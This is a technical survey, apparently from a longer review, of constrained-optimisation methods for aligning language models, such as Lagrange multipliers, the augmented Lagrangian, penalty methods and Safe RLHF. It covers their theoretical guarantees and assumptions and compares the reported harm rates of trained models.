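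Sohrabi and colleagues tested damping on an image classifier that had to keep at most 30% of each layer active. With plain updates, the layers ended between 5.2 and 27.8 percentage points below the limit, so the network lost capacity it was allowed to keep. With damping, they ended between 1.7 points below and 0.1 points above, and accuracy on test images rose from 84.1% to 86.2%. In a similar test with a single limit for the whole network, too much damping left it over the limit. Momentum, a common way to speed up ordinary training, did not prevent the overshoot because it raises the multiplier fastest when the violation is already shrinking.

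The augmented Lagrangian deals with the problem by changing the function that the model minimises. For a constraint $g \le 0$, it is

$$L_\rho(\theta,\lambda) = \ell(\theta) + \frac{1}{2\rho}\Big(\max\big(0,\ \lambda + \rho\, g(\theta)\big)^2 - \lambda^2\Big)$$

Near or above the limit, the augmented Lagrangian equals the ordinary Lagrangian plus $\tfrac{\rho}{2} g^2$, so the penalty rises faster as the violation grows. Far enough below the limit, the constraint has no effect on the model update.

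The cosine example shows why the squared term helps. With $\varepsilon = 0.6$ and the correct multiplier of 0.75, the ordinary Lagrangian has a second derivative of −1.25 at the solution. The solution is therefore a local maximum, and gradient descent moves away from it. The squared term adds $0.64\rho$ to the second derivative, so any $\rho$ above about 1.95 makes the solution a local minimum. With $\varepsilon = 0.9$, $\rho$ would have to be above 12. The required $\rho$ depends on the solution, which the trainer does not yet know.

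Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025) prove in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* that when a constraint requires an exact value, damped updates and the augmented Lagrangian produce the same sequence of model parameters, provided that $\omega = \rho$ and the starting points match. When a constraint sets only an upper limit, the paths can differ, but the two methods can settle at the same solutions. This explains why damped updates solved the cosine example at every limit that Ramirez and colleagues tried.

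The proof assumes one model update between changes of the multiplier. If a developer makes several, Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend using the augmented Lagrangian itself. For neural networks, their guarantee also applies only to runs that start close enough to a solution. Raising $\rho$ or $\omega$ too far slows training, because it makes the function much steeper in some directions than in others.

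There is less evidence for language models. Hounie and colleagues fine-tuned small language models with the augmented Lagrangian, giving each training example its own multiplier, and found that it outperformed the ordinary Lagrangian. The strength of the squared term had little effect on the results. Li and colleagues instead apply a predictive correction to both the model and the multiplier. They prove that the final model converges to the solution if training can choose any probabilities for the answers, and that it comes within some distance of the solution with a real network. Their proof assumes that some model satisfies every constraint by some margin.

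### Penalties that act only on violations

Fixed penalties remain popular because they need only one loss and the usual training software, and they often give acceptable results. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that damping brings back some of the tuning that constraints should remove, but they argue that an acceptable trade-off may still not meet a requirement. They would build a requirement into the model where it is simple enough. For example, a developer can stop a chatbot from producing a banned token by setting that token's probability to zero, but can't prevent harmful advice this way.

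Ramirez and colleagues exempt classical penalty methods from this criticism and count them as proper constrained optimisation. These methods penalise a model only for the amount by which it exceeds the limit. In the cosine example, this means minimising $\cos x + w\max(0, \sin x - 0.6)$. Up to the limit the penalty is zero, so minimising $\cos x$ moves $x$ up to 0.644, where the total is 0.8. Past the limit the curve is again an arch, so only its far end, where the total is $0.4w$, could be lower. Any weight above 2 therefore gives exactly the right answer. The threshold stays in the formula, and going below it does not reduce the penalty further.

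Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, use this kind of penalty to train a chatbot. The method builds on Safe RLHF, an earlier one that combines a cost model with a Lagrange multiplier. Pandit and colleagues maximise

$$J_R - w \max(0,\ J_C - d)$$

where $J_R$ is the average reward, $J_C$ the average cost and $d$ the threshold. They call the penalty fixed because $w$ stays the same throughout training.

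They prove that if rewards are at most $R_{\max}$ and the weight is at least $R_{\max}/m$, the best model under this formula exceeds the threshold by no more than $m$, and its reward is at least as high as that of the best model that stays within the threshold. If the model exceeded the threshold by more than $m$, its penalty would be larger than $R_{\max}$ and its total would be negative. A model within the threshold has no penalty and a total of at least zero, so it would be better. That total is guaranteed to be at least zero only if rewards are never negative, but the theorem as stated allows negative rewards. Doubling the required weight repairs the proof.

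The guarantee is weaker than the word "certifiable" suggests. As Pandit and colleagues acknowledge, it covers the average cost assigned by the cost model, so individual answers can still be harmful. It also applies to the best possible model, which training may not find. It can also require a very large weight, at least 200 when rewards range from 0 to 10 and the permitted excess is 0.05. Pandit and colleagues trained with a weight of 20. At 30, every answer in their test scored as safe, but many became less helpful. They concede that the right weight depends on the task, so the developer must still search for it.

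Pandit and colleagues define the cost as a number between 0 and 1 but report thresholds of −0.4 and −0.5, which raises a further doubt. If training used the cost on that scale, no model could meet the threshold, so the penalty would never switch off and would behave like an ordinary fixed penalty.

Their experiments compare the new penalty with the multiplier, and a new cost model with the one from Safe RLHF. The test used JailbreakBench, a public set of 200 prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Human reviewers judged these shares of the answers safe:

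| | Lagrange multiplier | Penalty on violations |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF's cost model | 57.0% | 67.5% |
| New cost model | 71.0% | 91.5% |

Each change helped, but the cost model helped slightly more than the penalty. The penalty may have helped partly because of its size. When Pandit and colleagues let the weight vary between 3 and 10 in a separate test, many answers to such prompts remained unsafe. Even the best combination gave 17 unsafe answers to the 200 prompts.

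### A multiplier that never stops growing

A multiplier, unlike a constant weight, can also show the trainer that a limit may be out of reach. Suppose the limit is 2% but no available model can get below 3%. The violation is always at least 0.01, so with a dual step size of 10 the multiplier rises by at least 0.1 at every step. After 1,000 steps it is at least 100, and helpfulness has almost no influence on training. According to Ramirez and colleagues, a multiplier that keeps growing is often a sign that the model cannot satisfy the constraint.

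It can have other causes, which the trainer should rule out before anyone relaxes the limit. The run may have been too short. In the classification test, a dual step size of 0.001 had raised the multiplier only to 1.63 when training ended, and the average probability was still 60%. The cost model may also be inaccurate. When Pandit and colleagues gave Safe RLHF's cost model 466 answers that the dataset labelled safe, it marked 422 of them as unsafe. With such a cost model, the measured harm rate could stay above 2% even if the language model never gave a harmful answer. If the run was long enough and the cost model is accurate, the problem is probably infeasible.

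## What the theorems on constrained learning guarantee

Researchers have proved several theorems about whether a model trained under constraints will stay within its limits on new data, and how far its performance falls short of the best possible. Each theorem holds only under certain conditions on the data, the losses and the model, so its value as evidence depends on whether a developer can show that these conditions hold.

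### Probably approximately correct constrained learning

Chamon and Ribeiro start from probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a standard definition of success for a method that sees only a sample of the data. The method must return, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a model whose average loss is within $\epsilon$ of the lowest in its class. Their constrained version, PACC, adds approximate feasibility, with its margin of $\epsilon$ on each average limit, and compares the model $\phi$ with $P^\star$, the lowest loss among the feasible models in the class:

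$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_0}\big[\ell_0(\phi(x),y)\big] \le P^\star + \epsilon$$

The model must also satisfy each pointwise constraint, $\ell_j(\phi(x),y) \le c_j$, on at least a share $1-\epsilon$ of the inputs.

The margin $\epsilon$ therefore has two meanings. A model may exceed an average limit by at most $\epsilon$, but it may exceed a pointwise limit by any amount on a fraction $\epsilon$ of the inputs. For example, the screening assistant's robustness constraint lets a hidden instruction raise an application's chance of recommendation by at most 2 percentage points. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, an instruction could still raise that chance from 5% to 95% for one in every 100 applications.

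Chamon and Ribeiro prove that a learner achieves this if the losses are bounded, if it solves the constrained problem exactly on its sample, and if it has at least

$$N = C\,\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

independent examples from each population $\mathcal{D}_i$. Here $C$ is a constant that does not depend on the problem and that the theorem leaves unspecified. The complexity $d$ is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the model class, the largest number of inputs to which the class can give every possible combination of yes-or-no labels. A rule that accepts every applicant above some score has $d = 1$. By moving the cut-off, it can accept or reject any single applicant, but it can never accept the weaker of two applicants and reject the stronger. Neural networks with more parameters usually have a larger $d$.

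The proof uses a fact from ordinary learning theory. With $N$ examples, the sample average is probably within $\epsilon$ of the population average for every model in the class at once. A model that meets a limit on the sample therefore exceeds it by at most $\epsilon$ on the population. Ordinary learning relies on the same bound, so Chamon and Ribeiro conclude that constrained learning is no harder, in the sense that it needs no more data. Finding the constrained solution can still take far more computation.

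Adding limits weakens the guarantee only slightly. The proof gives each limit its own chance of failure, so a developer who wants 95% confidence that all ten limits hold can allow a 0.5% chance of failure for each. This raises the logarithm from about 3 to about 5.3.

### The sample size for a large model

Suppose a class of models has $d = 10^9$, a plausible order of magnitude for a network with a billion parameters. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives

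$$N \approx C \times \frac{10^9 + 3}{0.0001} \approx C \times 10^{13}$$

That is ten trillion examples from each population, multiplied by the unknown constant. For a harm constraint, the answer in each example must be judged harmful or not. At 200,000 reports a year, the screening assistant would take 50 million years to produce ten trillion examples.

A margin of one percentage point is also too loose for the assistant, because the guarantee would allow 1.1% harmful reports when the limit is 0.1%. Reducing the margin to 0.01 points, which would allow 0.11%, would increase the number of examples needed to about $10^{17}$.

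A model trained on less data than these figures may still stay within its limits, because the theorem covers every possible population and every model in the class, including models that training would never produce. Large networks usually perform much better on new data than such bounds guarantee. But a developer with a realistic dataset cannot cite the theorem as evidence about a large model, because the dataset is too small for the theorem to apply. A test on fresh data concerns only the finished model, so the number of judged answers needed does not depend on $d$, and about 15,000 are enough for the same margin and confidence.

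### The duality gap

The theorem also assumes that the learner solves the constrained problem on its sample. Nobody knows how to guarantee this for a neural network, which is why developers adjust multipliers instead. Ideally, that procedure solves the dual problem:

$$D^\star = \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \min_{\theta}\ \Big[\ell(\theta) + \lambda\big(h(\theta) - c\big)\Big]$$

A feasible model's Lagrangian is never higher than its loss, so $D^\star$ cannot exceed $P^\star$, the loss of the best feasible model. The duality gap is $P^\star - D^\star$.

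The three invented language models from the comparison with fixed penalties have such a gap. Model A scored 80 for helpfulness with 5% harmful answers, B scored 70 with 2%, and C scored 66 with none. Let the multiplier be $w$ per percentage point above or below the 2% limit. The models' combined scores are then

$$A:\ 80 - 3w, \qquad B:\ 70, \qquad C:\ 66 + 2w$$

Because the aim is now to maximise helpfulness, the dual problem is to find the $w$ that minimises the highest of these scores. This happens at $w = 2.8$, where A and C tie at 71.6. The best feasible model, B, has a helpfulness of 70, so the gap is 1.6 points. At this multiplier, training would return either A, which is 3 points over the limit, or C, which is 4 points less helpful than B.

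Mixing the models removes the gap. If an operator sends 40% of prompts, chosen at random, to A and the rest to C, the harm rate is 2% and the average helpfulness is 71.6, which equals the dual value. If a single available model behaved like this mixture, it would be the best feasible model and there would be no gap. A richer class of models is more likely to contain one close to the mixture, so its gap tends to be smaller.

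Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024), in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, state this precisely. They compare the networks a developer can train with an ideal class of functions that contains every mixture of its members. If the losses are convex in the model's output, meaning that averaging two outputs never gives a loss above the average of the two losses, the ideal class has no gap. For the real networks, an earlier result gives

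$$P^\star - D^\star \le M\nu\,\big(1 + \|\tilde\lambda\|_1\big)$$

Here $\nu$ is the largest distance from any ideal function to the nearest function a network can compute, and $M$ limits how fast the losses change with the output. The last factor contains the sum of the multipliers for a slightly modified dual problem. With $M = 1$, $\nu = 0.01$ and multipliers that add up to 4, the gap is at most 0.05. Stricter constraints usually mean larger multipliers and a weaker bound.

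### Why a small gap does not ensure a feasible model

A dual method can find almost exactly the right value and still return a model that violates a constraint, as happened with model A. Elenter and colleagues show this with a small network trained to predict reoffending on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants. They required its predictions to change little when only a person's recorded gender or race changed. After accuracy had settled, the network violated all but one of the constraints in 30–45% of training iterations, and at least one constraint in 85% of them. A developer who stopped at an arbitrary iteration would probably have got a model that violated a constraint.

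*Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (2021), an earlier paper by Chamon, Ribeiro and two colleagues, calls the difficulty of recovering a good model from good multipliers a fundamental limitation of duality. The paper guarantees feasibility by choosing at random among the models produced during training. Elenter and colleagues object that this requires storing an ever-growing number of models, and that random choice makes decisions harder to explain. Two people with identical records could receive different predictions because the system picked different models for them.

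They therefore ask how far a single model trained to minimise the Lagrangian at the best multipliers can be from the limits. Under several conditions, they prove that each of its constraint values differs from the ideal solution's by at most a quantity proportional to $\sqrt{\nu}$. If a richer model class reduces $\nu$ by a factor of 100 and nothing else changes, this bound on the violation falls only by a factor of 10, while the bound on the gap falls by a factor of 100. In their experiment, increasing the network's capacity cut the largest violation by up to a factor of ten, and the final model was about as accurate and as fair as the randomised one.

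This result revises a stronger claim by Chamon and Ribeiro, who concluded in 2020 that the dual method loses some performance with a real network but still satisfies the constraints, apart from error due to limited data. Their proof uses a saddle point, which is a pair consisting of a model and a set of multipliers, each optimal given the other. No saddle point exists when there is a duality gap.

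The newer theorem also has demanding conditions. Some function in the ideal class must meet every limit by a margin, and the constraints must not duplicate one another at the ideal solution, a solution the developer does not know. The value of $\nu$ is hard to determine even for a small network. The convexity requirement also excludes many quantities that a regulator would recognise. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is convex in the output, but the share of wrong decisions is not, because a decision switches abruptly from right to wrong as the output changes.

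### Closing the gap with the augmented Lagrangian

*AL-COLE* (Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro, 2025) removes the gap by changing the Lagrangian instead of enriching the model class. It uses the augmented Lagrangian, whose squared term penalizes large violations more heavily. In the three-model example, with $w = 2.8$ and a penalty strength of $\rho = 1$, the scores become 67.1 for A, 70 for B and 69.6 for C. Model B now has the highest score, and its 70 is both the dual value and the best feasible value.

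They prove that the gap is zero for the real, non-convex problem if the losses are continuous and bounded and the set of nearly feasible, nearly optimal parameter settings is closed and bounded. Further conditions guarantee that the best multipliers are finite. The losses must be twice differentiable in the parameters, the active constraints must not duplicate one another at the solution, and the Lagrangian must curve upwards there in every direction that leaves those constraints unchanged. If $\zeta$ is the largest difference between a sample average and its population average for any model in the class, the trained model then exceeds each limit by at most $\zeta$. Its loss differs from the best by at most

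$$(2 + \Delta_\lambda)\,\zeta + \Delta_\alpha\, m\, \zeta^2$$

where $m$ is the number of constraints, $\Delta_\lambda$ is the larger sum of the best multipliers for the population and the sample, and $\Delta_\alpha$ is the larger of the two corresponding penalty strengths. With $\zeta = 0.01$, one constraint, multipliers that sum to 3 and a penalty strength of 10, the loss is within 0.051 of the best. The bound has no $\nu$ in it, so enough data can make the error as small as the developer likes. But $\zeta$ must hold for every model in the class at once, which for a large model brings back the ten trillion examples.

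Two of the conditions fail for a standard language model. Its attention layers, which let each token draw on earlier ones, multiply two matrices of parameters. If a developer multiplies one matrix by 1,000 and divides the other by 1,000, every answer stays the same. The set of equally good parameter settings is therefore unbounded, unless the developer caps the parameters. Even with a cap, the Lagrangian is flat along this rescaling instead of curving upwards. Boero and colleagues concede that the conditions at the solution are hard to verify and say researchers typically assume them.

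The method may still work when the conditions fail. On the COMPAS data, the ordinary Lagrangian's final network changed its prediction for 7.6% of people when only their gender changed, and the augmented version reduced this to 1.5% with slightly better accuracy. But the convergence theorem assumes that successive training stages get ever closer to the lowest possible value of the augmented Lagrangian. A developer can't confirm this by watching the loss, because it may stop falling before it reaches that value.

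### Guarantees for losses that are not convex

In *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes*, Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias (2026) keep the ordinary Lagrangian but drop the requirement that losses be convex. They argue that error rates, recall and many fairness measures are not convex in the prediction, so a model trained with a convex substitute may violate the original constraint.

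Their proof replaces random mixing with splicing, using one function on some inputs and another on the rest. In the three-model example, an operator could assign a representative 40% of prompts to A and the others to C, again reaching 2% harm and 71.6 helpfulness. The proof must be able to split the inputs in any required proportion, so Rahimi and colleagues assume that no single input has a positive probability. This assumption is reasonable for continuous measurements such as temperature but fails for text prompts, which are sequences of tokens from a finite vocabulary. Their theorem therefore does not directly cover language models.

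The learner searches a class of smooth functions built from a kernel, a formula for the similarity of two inputs. The class can approximate almost any function, including a spliced one. To avoid fitting noise, the learner limits the complexity of its functions and relaxes this limit as the sample grows. Rahimi and colleagues also assume that the losses are bounded and change at a limited rate, and that some function meets every constraint with a margin $\xi$. They prove that under these conditions the learner can estimate the best achievable value to any desired accuracy, with no error left over from the choice of model class.

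The amount of data needed depends on the population. Under an extra condition on how easily simple functions approach the optimum, the required sample grows roughly as $1/\epsilon^4$, so halving the margin of error takes about 16 times as many examples. The required sample also grows as $\xi$ shrinks, so limits that the available functions can barely meet require far more data. Rahimi and colleagues prove that no single sample size works for every population, even without constraints, so a developer who does not know the population cannot calculate how many examples are enough.

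Knowing the best value does not give the developer a feasible model. Near the best multipliers, several functions may tie, and the dual solution determines only an average of their constraint values. Rahimi and colleagues measure the resulting error by a quantity they call the closure–realization gap. This gap is zero if the dual function has a well-defined slope at the best multipliers, and then enough data gives a model that is both nearly feasible and nearly optimal. Otherwise, an error may remain even with unlimited data. For example, they construct a one-dimensional problem with a gap of 0.25, in which a learner that picks the wrong one of two tied functions exceeds the limit by that amount.

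The feasibility results also need a recovery condition, which is that the functions learned from data approach the right solutions as the sample grows. Rahimi and colleagues write that this is the only one of their assumptions a reader is "entitled to be suspicious of". They have a general test for it when almost every input has a unique best prediction, but not for problems with ties, which are the ones where a violation may remain. They criticise AL-COLE for its curvature conditions and for requiring developers to tune the penalty strength, but their recovery condition is no easier for a developer to confirm.

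### Language models and the set of all answer distributions

Language models have an advantage over ordinary classifiers here because they already sample answers from a probability distribution. A 40–60 mixture of two models' distributions is also a valid distribution. If a developer could choose any distribution for every prompt, the available models would include all mixtures and the duality gap would vanish.

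Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, use this fact to calculate the multipliers before training. They maximise the usual reward minus the price for drifting from the reference model, and require the average safety score to improve by at least $b$. If some set of answer probabilities improves safety by more than $b$, there is no gap, and the dual function for one constraint is

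$$D(\lambda) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\ln \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\, e^{(r(x,y) + \lambda h(x,y))/\beta}\right]$$

where $h$ is the answer's safety score minus the reference model's average score and minus $b$. Because the reward minus the price for drift should be as high as possible, the best multiplier is the one that minimises $D$. Every term depends only on answers from the reference model, so the developer can score a batch of them, find the best $\lambda$ numerically and train the language model once.

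A small example shows how this works. Suppose a prompt has one safe and one harmful answer, and the reference model gives the harmful one 5% of the time. The harmful answer earns one point more reward, and $\beta = 1$. Training for reward alone would raise its share to 12.5%. If a harmful answer also has a cost of 1, the odds of a harmful answer under the ideal model are

$$\frac{0.05}{0.95}\, e^{1-\lambda}$$

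A 2% limit means odds of 2 to 98, which gives $\lambda \approx 1.95$ without any training.

Huang and colleagues tried the method on a 7-billion-parameter model, with 128 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and eight safety targets. The calculation predicted the trained models' safety gains well, and the models nearly met their targets. However, the researchers used the same safety model to set the targets and measure the results, so this agreement shows that training produced roughly the intended gains on that model's scores, but doesn't show that people would find the answers safe.

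Huang and colleagues also prove that the shortfall caused by an inaccurate safety model is at most proportional to the model's error, measured on answers from the reference model. Developers can estimate this error by comparing the safety model's scores with human judgements of those answers. The estimate is less reliable for answers that the reference model rarely gives, and training moves the language model towards such answers. The theorem describes the ideal answer probabilities and does not cover the additional error of a real network.

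### The additional gap of a real language model

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, put a bound on that additional error. They assume that for every possible set of answer probabilities, some setting of the network's parameters comes within $\nu$ of it on every prompt. The distance covers both the answer probabilities and the drift from the reference model. If some real model also meets every limit with enough room, the duality gap is at most

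$$\big(M + \beta + M\|\lambda\|_1\big)\,\nu$$

where $M$ now stands for the largest absolute value of any reward or constraint score, and $\lambda$ contains the best multipliers for slightly stricter limits. With $M = 10$, $\beta = 0.1$, a multiplier of 2 and $\nu = 0.01$, the gap is at most 0.301 on the reward scale. According to Zhang and colleagues, the errors in the objective and in the constraints are proportional to $\sqrt{\nu}$, as they were for simpler networks.

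The assumption is much too strong if taken literally, because it covers every possible set of answer probabilities, including one that gives each prompt a different, randomly chosen poem. A network of fixed size cannot store a separate poem for every possible prompt, so its $\nu$ is large and the bound guarantees little. Zhang and colleagues defend a small $\nu$ by arguing that very large networks can approximate almost any function and that developers keep aligned models close to the reference model. A network probably needs to match only the ideal models for the relevant multipliers, which is far easier, but a developer has no simple way to measure how closely it matches them.

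Zhang and colleagues also propose a method that accounts for the real network by retraining it after each change to the multipliers. In their experiments, this method satisfied the safety constraints better than training once with multipliers calculated in advance. This result supports the objection that a multiplier suited to the ideal model can be wrong for a real one.

*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the Lagrangian to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a reinforcement-learning stage. The method gets its information about rewards from a model already trained with ordinary DPO. The paper proves bounds on the loss of performance and the violation of the constraint, but leaves models with parameters to future work because the problem can then be non-convex.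 The bounds therefore do not yet cover any deployable language model, since all of them have parameters.

### Which assumptions a developer can check

| Source | What the theorem bounds | Main assumptions | Can a developer check them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chamon and Ribeiro | Loss and average violations, to within $\epsilon$; share of inputs that break a pointwise limit | Bounded losses, enough independent examples, exact solution on the sample | The losses and the number of examples, yes; the exact solution, not for a neural network |
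| Elenter and colleagues | Duality gap and the violation by a single model | Convex losses, a rich model class, a strictly feasible function, constraints that do not duplicate one another | Convexity, yes; the richness of the class and the behaviour at the ideal solution, generally no |
| Boero and colleagues | Loss and violation due to limited data, with no duality gap | Bounded set of good parameters, smooth losses, upward curvature at the solution, sample averages accurate for every model | Smoothness, yes; boundedness and curvature fail for standard language models |
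| Rahimi and colleagues | Error in the best value; violation up to the closure–realization gap | No input with positive probability, bounded losses, a strictly feasible function, the recovery condition | The losses, yes; the recovery condition, rarely; text prompts violate the condition on inputs |
| Huang and colleagues | Shortfall in reward and safety due to inaccurate scores, for ideal answer probabilities | Some answer probabilities exceed the safety target; accurate reward and safety models | The target, yes, using the safety model's scores; accuracy, partly, using human judgements |
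| Zhang and colleagues | Duality gap and errors in reward and constraints for a real network | The network can approximate all answer probabilities; some real model meets the limits with room to spare | The approximation, no, and it is implausible if taken literally; the room to spare, only if $\nu$ is known |
| *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* | Loss of performance and constraint violation | Freely chosen answer probabilities; preferences that depend only on differences in score | The first is false for any real language model; preference data can test the second |

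## Limiting harmful answers on average, in the worst cases and for each prompt

A limit on harm can apply to the average over all answers, to the worst few per cent, to each prompt or to every answer. Most researchers who train language models under constraints have limited the average, because they can estimate it from a sample. But a limit on the average lets very safe answers offset harmful ones, so since 2024 several groups have tried stricter limits. All the models in the experiments below have 8 billion parameters or fewer, far fewer than the leading models of 2026.

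### Separate labels for helpfulness and harm

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the average limit to RLHF. The paper started from Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that often gave harmful answers. If asked how to become a serial killer, such a model might refuse or give a complete, well-organised plan. People judging which answer is better must weigh helpfulness against harm, and they do this differently.

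Dai and colleagues therefore asked their annotators separate questions. The annotators first marked each answer as safe or harmful, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They then ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Their agreement rate was 69% for helpfulness and 67% for safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

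The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. The cost model learns from both the harm rankings and the safety labels. For a pair in which people ranked $y_1$ as more harmful than $y_2$, training minimises

$$-\ln \sigma\big(C(y_1) - C(y_2)\big) - \ln \sigma\big(s_1\, C(y_1)\big) - \ln \sigma\big(s_2\, C(y_2)\big)$$

where $C$ is the cost, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $s$ is +1 for an answer with a "harmful" label and −1 for one with a "safe" label. The first term teaches the cost model to rank answers, and the other two teach it to put each answer on the correct side of zero. If the serial-killer plan has a cost of 2 and the refusal a cost of −3, the cost model predicts a 99% chance that people rank the plan as more harmful. It also predicts an 88% chance that they label the plan harmful and a 95% chance that they label the refusal safe.

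A cost of zero therefore means that people are equally likely to label an answer harmful or safe. A very high cost is harder to interpret, because it can mean either that the answer is severely harmful or only that the cost model predicts with near certainty that people would object to it. On test data, the cost models from three rounds of training put 85% to 96% of answers on the correct side of zero and ranked 74% to 76% of pairs correctly.

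### From every answer to the average answer

Dai and colleagues first state the requirement for every answer:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[R(y,x)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(y,x) \le 0 \ \text{ for every prompt } x \text{ and answer } y$$

They then replace it with a limit on the average:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[R(y,x)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[C(y,x)\big] + d \le 0$$

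The developer picks $d$, and a larger $d$ makes the limit stricter. Dai and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to guarantee that all possible answers are safe. It uses a sample of answers, which gives an estimate of the average cost but can't include every possible answer. More basically, a standard language model gives every sequence of tokens a nonzero probability, so it can't literally satisfy the first version unless something blocks the harmful answers.

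The replacement can allow a great deal of harm. Suppose the cost is −5 for a harmless answer and +20 for a severely harmful one, and $d$ is zero. If a share $p$ of the answers is severely harmful, the average cost is $-5 + 25p$, which stays within the limit as long as $p$ is at most 20%.

Setting $d$ to 4 reduces the permitted share of severe answers to 4%, but only while harmless answers have a cost of −5. If training turns them into emphatic refusals with a cost of −15, the average becomes $-15 + 35p$, and the same limit permits 31% severe answers. The developer therefore can't infer a harm rate from the threshold. A limit on the share of harmful answers, such as 2%, avoids this problem because each answer counts as either 0 or 1, so harmless answers can't offset harmful ones. But such a limit counts a rude remark the same as a bomb recipe.

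With costs of −5 and +20, the permitted share of severe answers depends heavily on what the limit of zero applies to:

| A limit of zero on | Largest permitted share of severe answers |
|---|---|
| The average cost of all answers | 20%, which could include every answer to some prompts |
| The average cost of the worst 5% of answers | 1% |
| The average cost of the answers to each prompt | 20% for each prompt |
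| The cost of each answer | None |

### What Safe RLHF achieved

Dai and colleagues trained the model with the combined score $R - \lambda C$ and adjusted the multiplier $\lambda$ according to the average cost. They ran three rounds, each with new answers, new labels and newly trained reward and cost models. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the model and added the prompts that worked to the training set.

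Human annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers on the evaluation set harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. The final model's Elo rating was also 364 points higher for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, these leads mean that people prefer its answers in about 89% of comparisons for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness. The evaluation prompts came from the 14 categories of harm, public safety datasets and the researchers' own attacks. Because many of these prompts were dangerous requests, the rate of harmful answers to everyday questions would probably be lower than 2.45%.

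This fall can't be attributed to the multiplier alone, because new prompts, labels and cost models were also introduced. A narrower test compared the multiplier with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100, using GPT-4 to judge the answers against those of the original model. The two lowest weights improved helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and the three highest did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 worked better, but not as well as Safe RLHF. Dai and colleagues tried no weights between 2 and 5, so this is good evidence that a coarse search fails, but weaker evidence that no fixed weight would work.

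Later researchers simplified the procedure without changing the limit. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, replace reinforcement learning with two rounds of a simpler method such as DPO, one for helpfulness and one for safety. The order does not matter in theory, because the ideal model multiplies each answer's original probability by

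$$e^{(r + \lambda g)/\beta} = e^{r/\beta} \cdot e^{\lambda g/\beta}$$

where $g$ is a safety score. A developer can apply the two factors one after the other. Wachi and colleagues report better helpfulness and harmlessness than Safe RLHF on Alpaca-7B, but their developer has to choose the weight on safety. HC-RLHF, another successor, adds a statistical guarantee about the average cost.

### Penalising each harmful answer

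In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call it "safety compensation" when safe answers offset harmful ones. In their example, a model answers two prompts at costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero even though the second answer is unsafe. In their experiments, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained with Safe RLHF had an average cost of −6.9, yet the cost model rated 23% of its answers unsafe.

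Their remedy is to replace the cost $C$ with $\max(0, C)$, so that a safe answer counts as zero however safe it is. A training step then works as follows:

1. The model answers a batch of prompts, and the cost model scores the answers.
2. The trainer separates the safe answers from the unsafe ones.
3. For safe answers, training uses only the helpfulness score. For unsafe ones, it uses helpfulness minus $\lambda$ times the cost, and divides the result by $1 + \lambda$ to keep the two groups on a similar scale.
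4. The weight $\lambda$ rises in proportion to the batch average of $\max(0, C)$, up to a ceiling.

If eight answers in a batch of ten have a cost of −5 and two have a cost of +20, the average cost is zero, so the multiplier in Safe RLHF would not change. The average of $\max(0, C)$ is 4, so with a step size of 0.1 the weight rises by 0.4, and it keeps rising as long as any answers are unsafe. It never falls, because the average of $\max(0, C)$ is never negative.

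For this reason, Peng and colleagues describe $\lambda$ as a penalty and not as a Lagrange multiplier. The usual proofs that multipliers find the right solution require that some model can score strictly below the limit, and no model can push $\max(0, C)$ below zero. They prove instead that if $\lambda$ may grow without bound, their problem is equivalent to requiring every answer to be safe. The ceiling, which they added because a fast-growing $\lambda$ is hard to control, breaks that equivalence. Once $\lambda$ reaches the ceiling, the method works like the penalty on violations that Pandit and colleagues use, except that each unsafe answer adds to the penalty. Pandit and colleagues penalise the amount by which the average exceeds the limit, so safe answers can still offset harmful ones.

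Peng and colleagues compared the methods on Alpaca-7B and the 3-billion-parameter Llama3.2-3B:

| Starting model and method | Safe answers according to the cost model | Safe answers according to GPT-4 | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before training | 44.0% | 23.7% | |
| Safe RLHF | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
| Stepwise method of Wachi and colleagues | 80.7% | 59.5% | −0.19 |
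| Rectified policy optimization | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama3.2-3B, before training | 41.6% | 22.0% | |
| Safe RLHF | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
| Stepwise method of Wachi and colleagues | 53.7% | 25.0% | +2.90 |
| Rectified policy optimization | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

The rectified method gave the safest models according to both judges, without a loss of helpfulness. The first column of results probably overstates their safety, because the same cost model had guided their training. GPT-4 judged mostly different prompts, so the gap between the two columns reflects the change of prompts as well as the change of judge. Even by the cost model's scores, 4% of the answers from one model and 8.5% from the other were unsafe, although the training problem required every answer to be safe.

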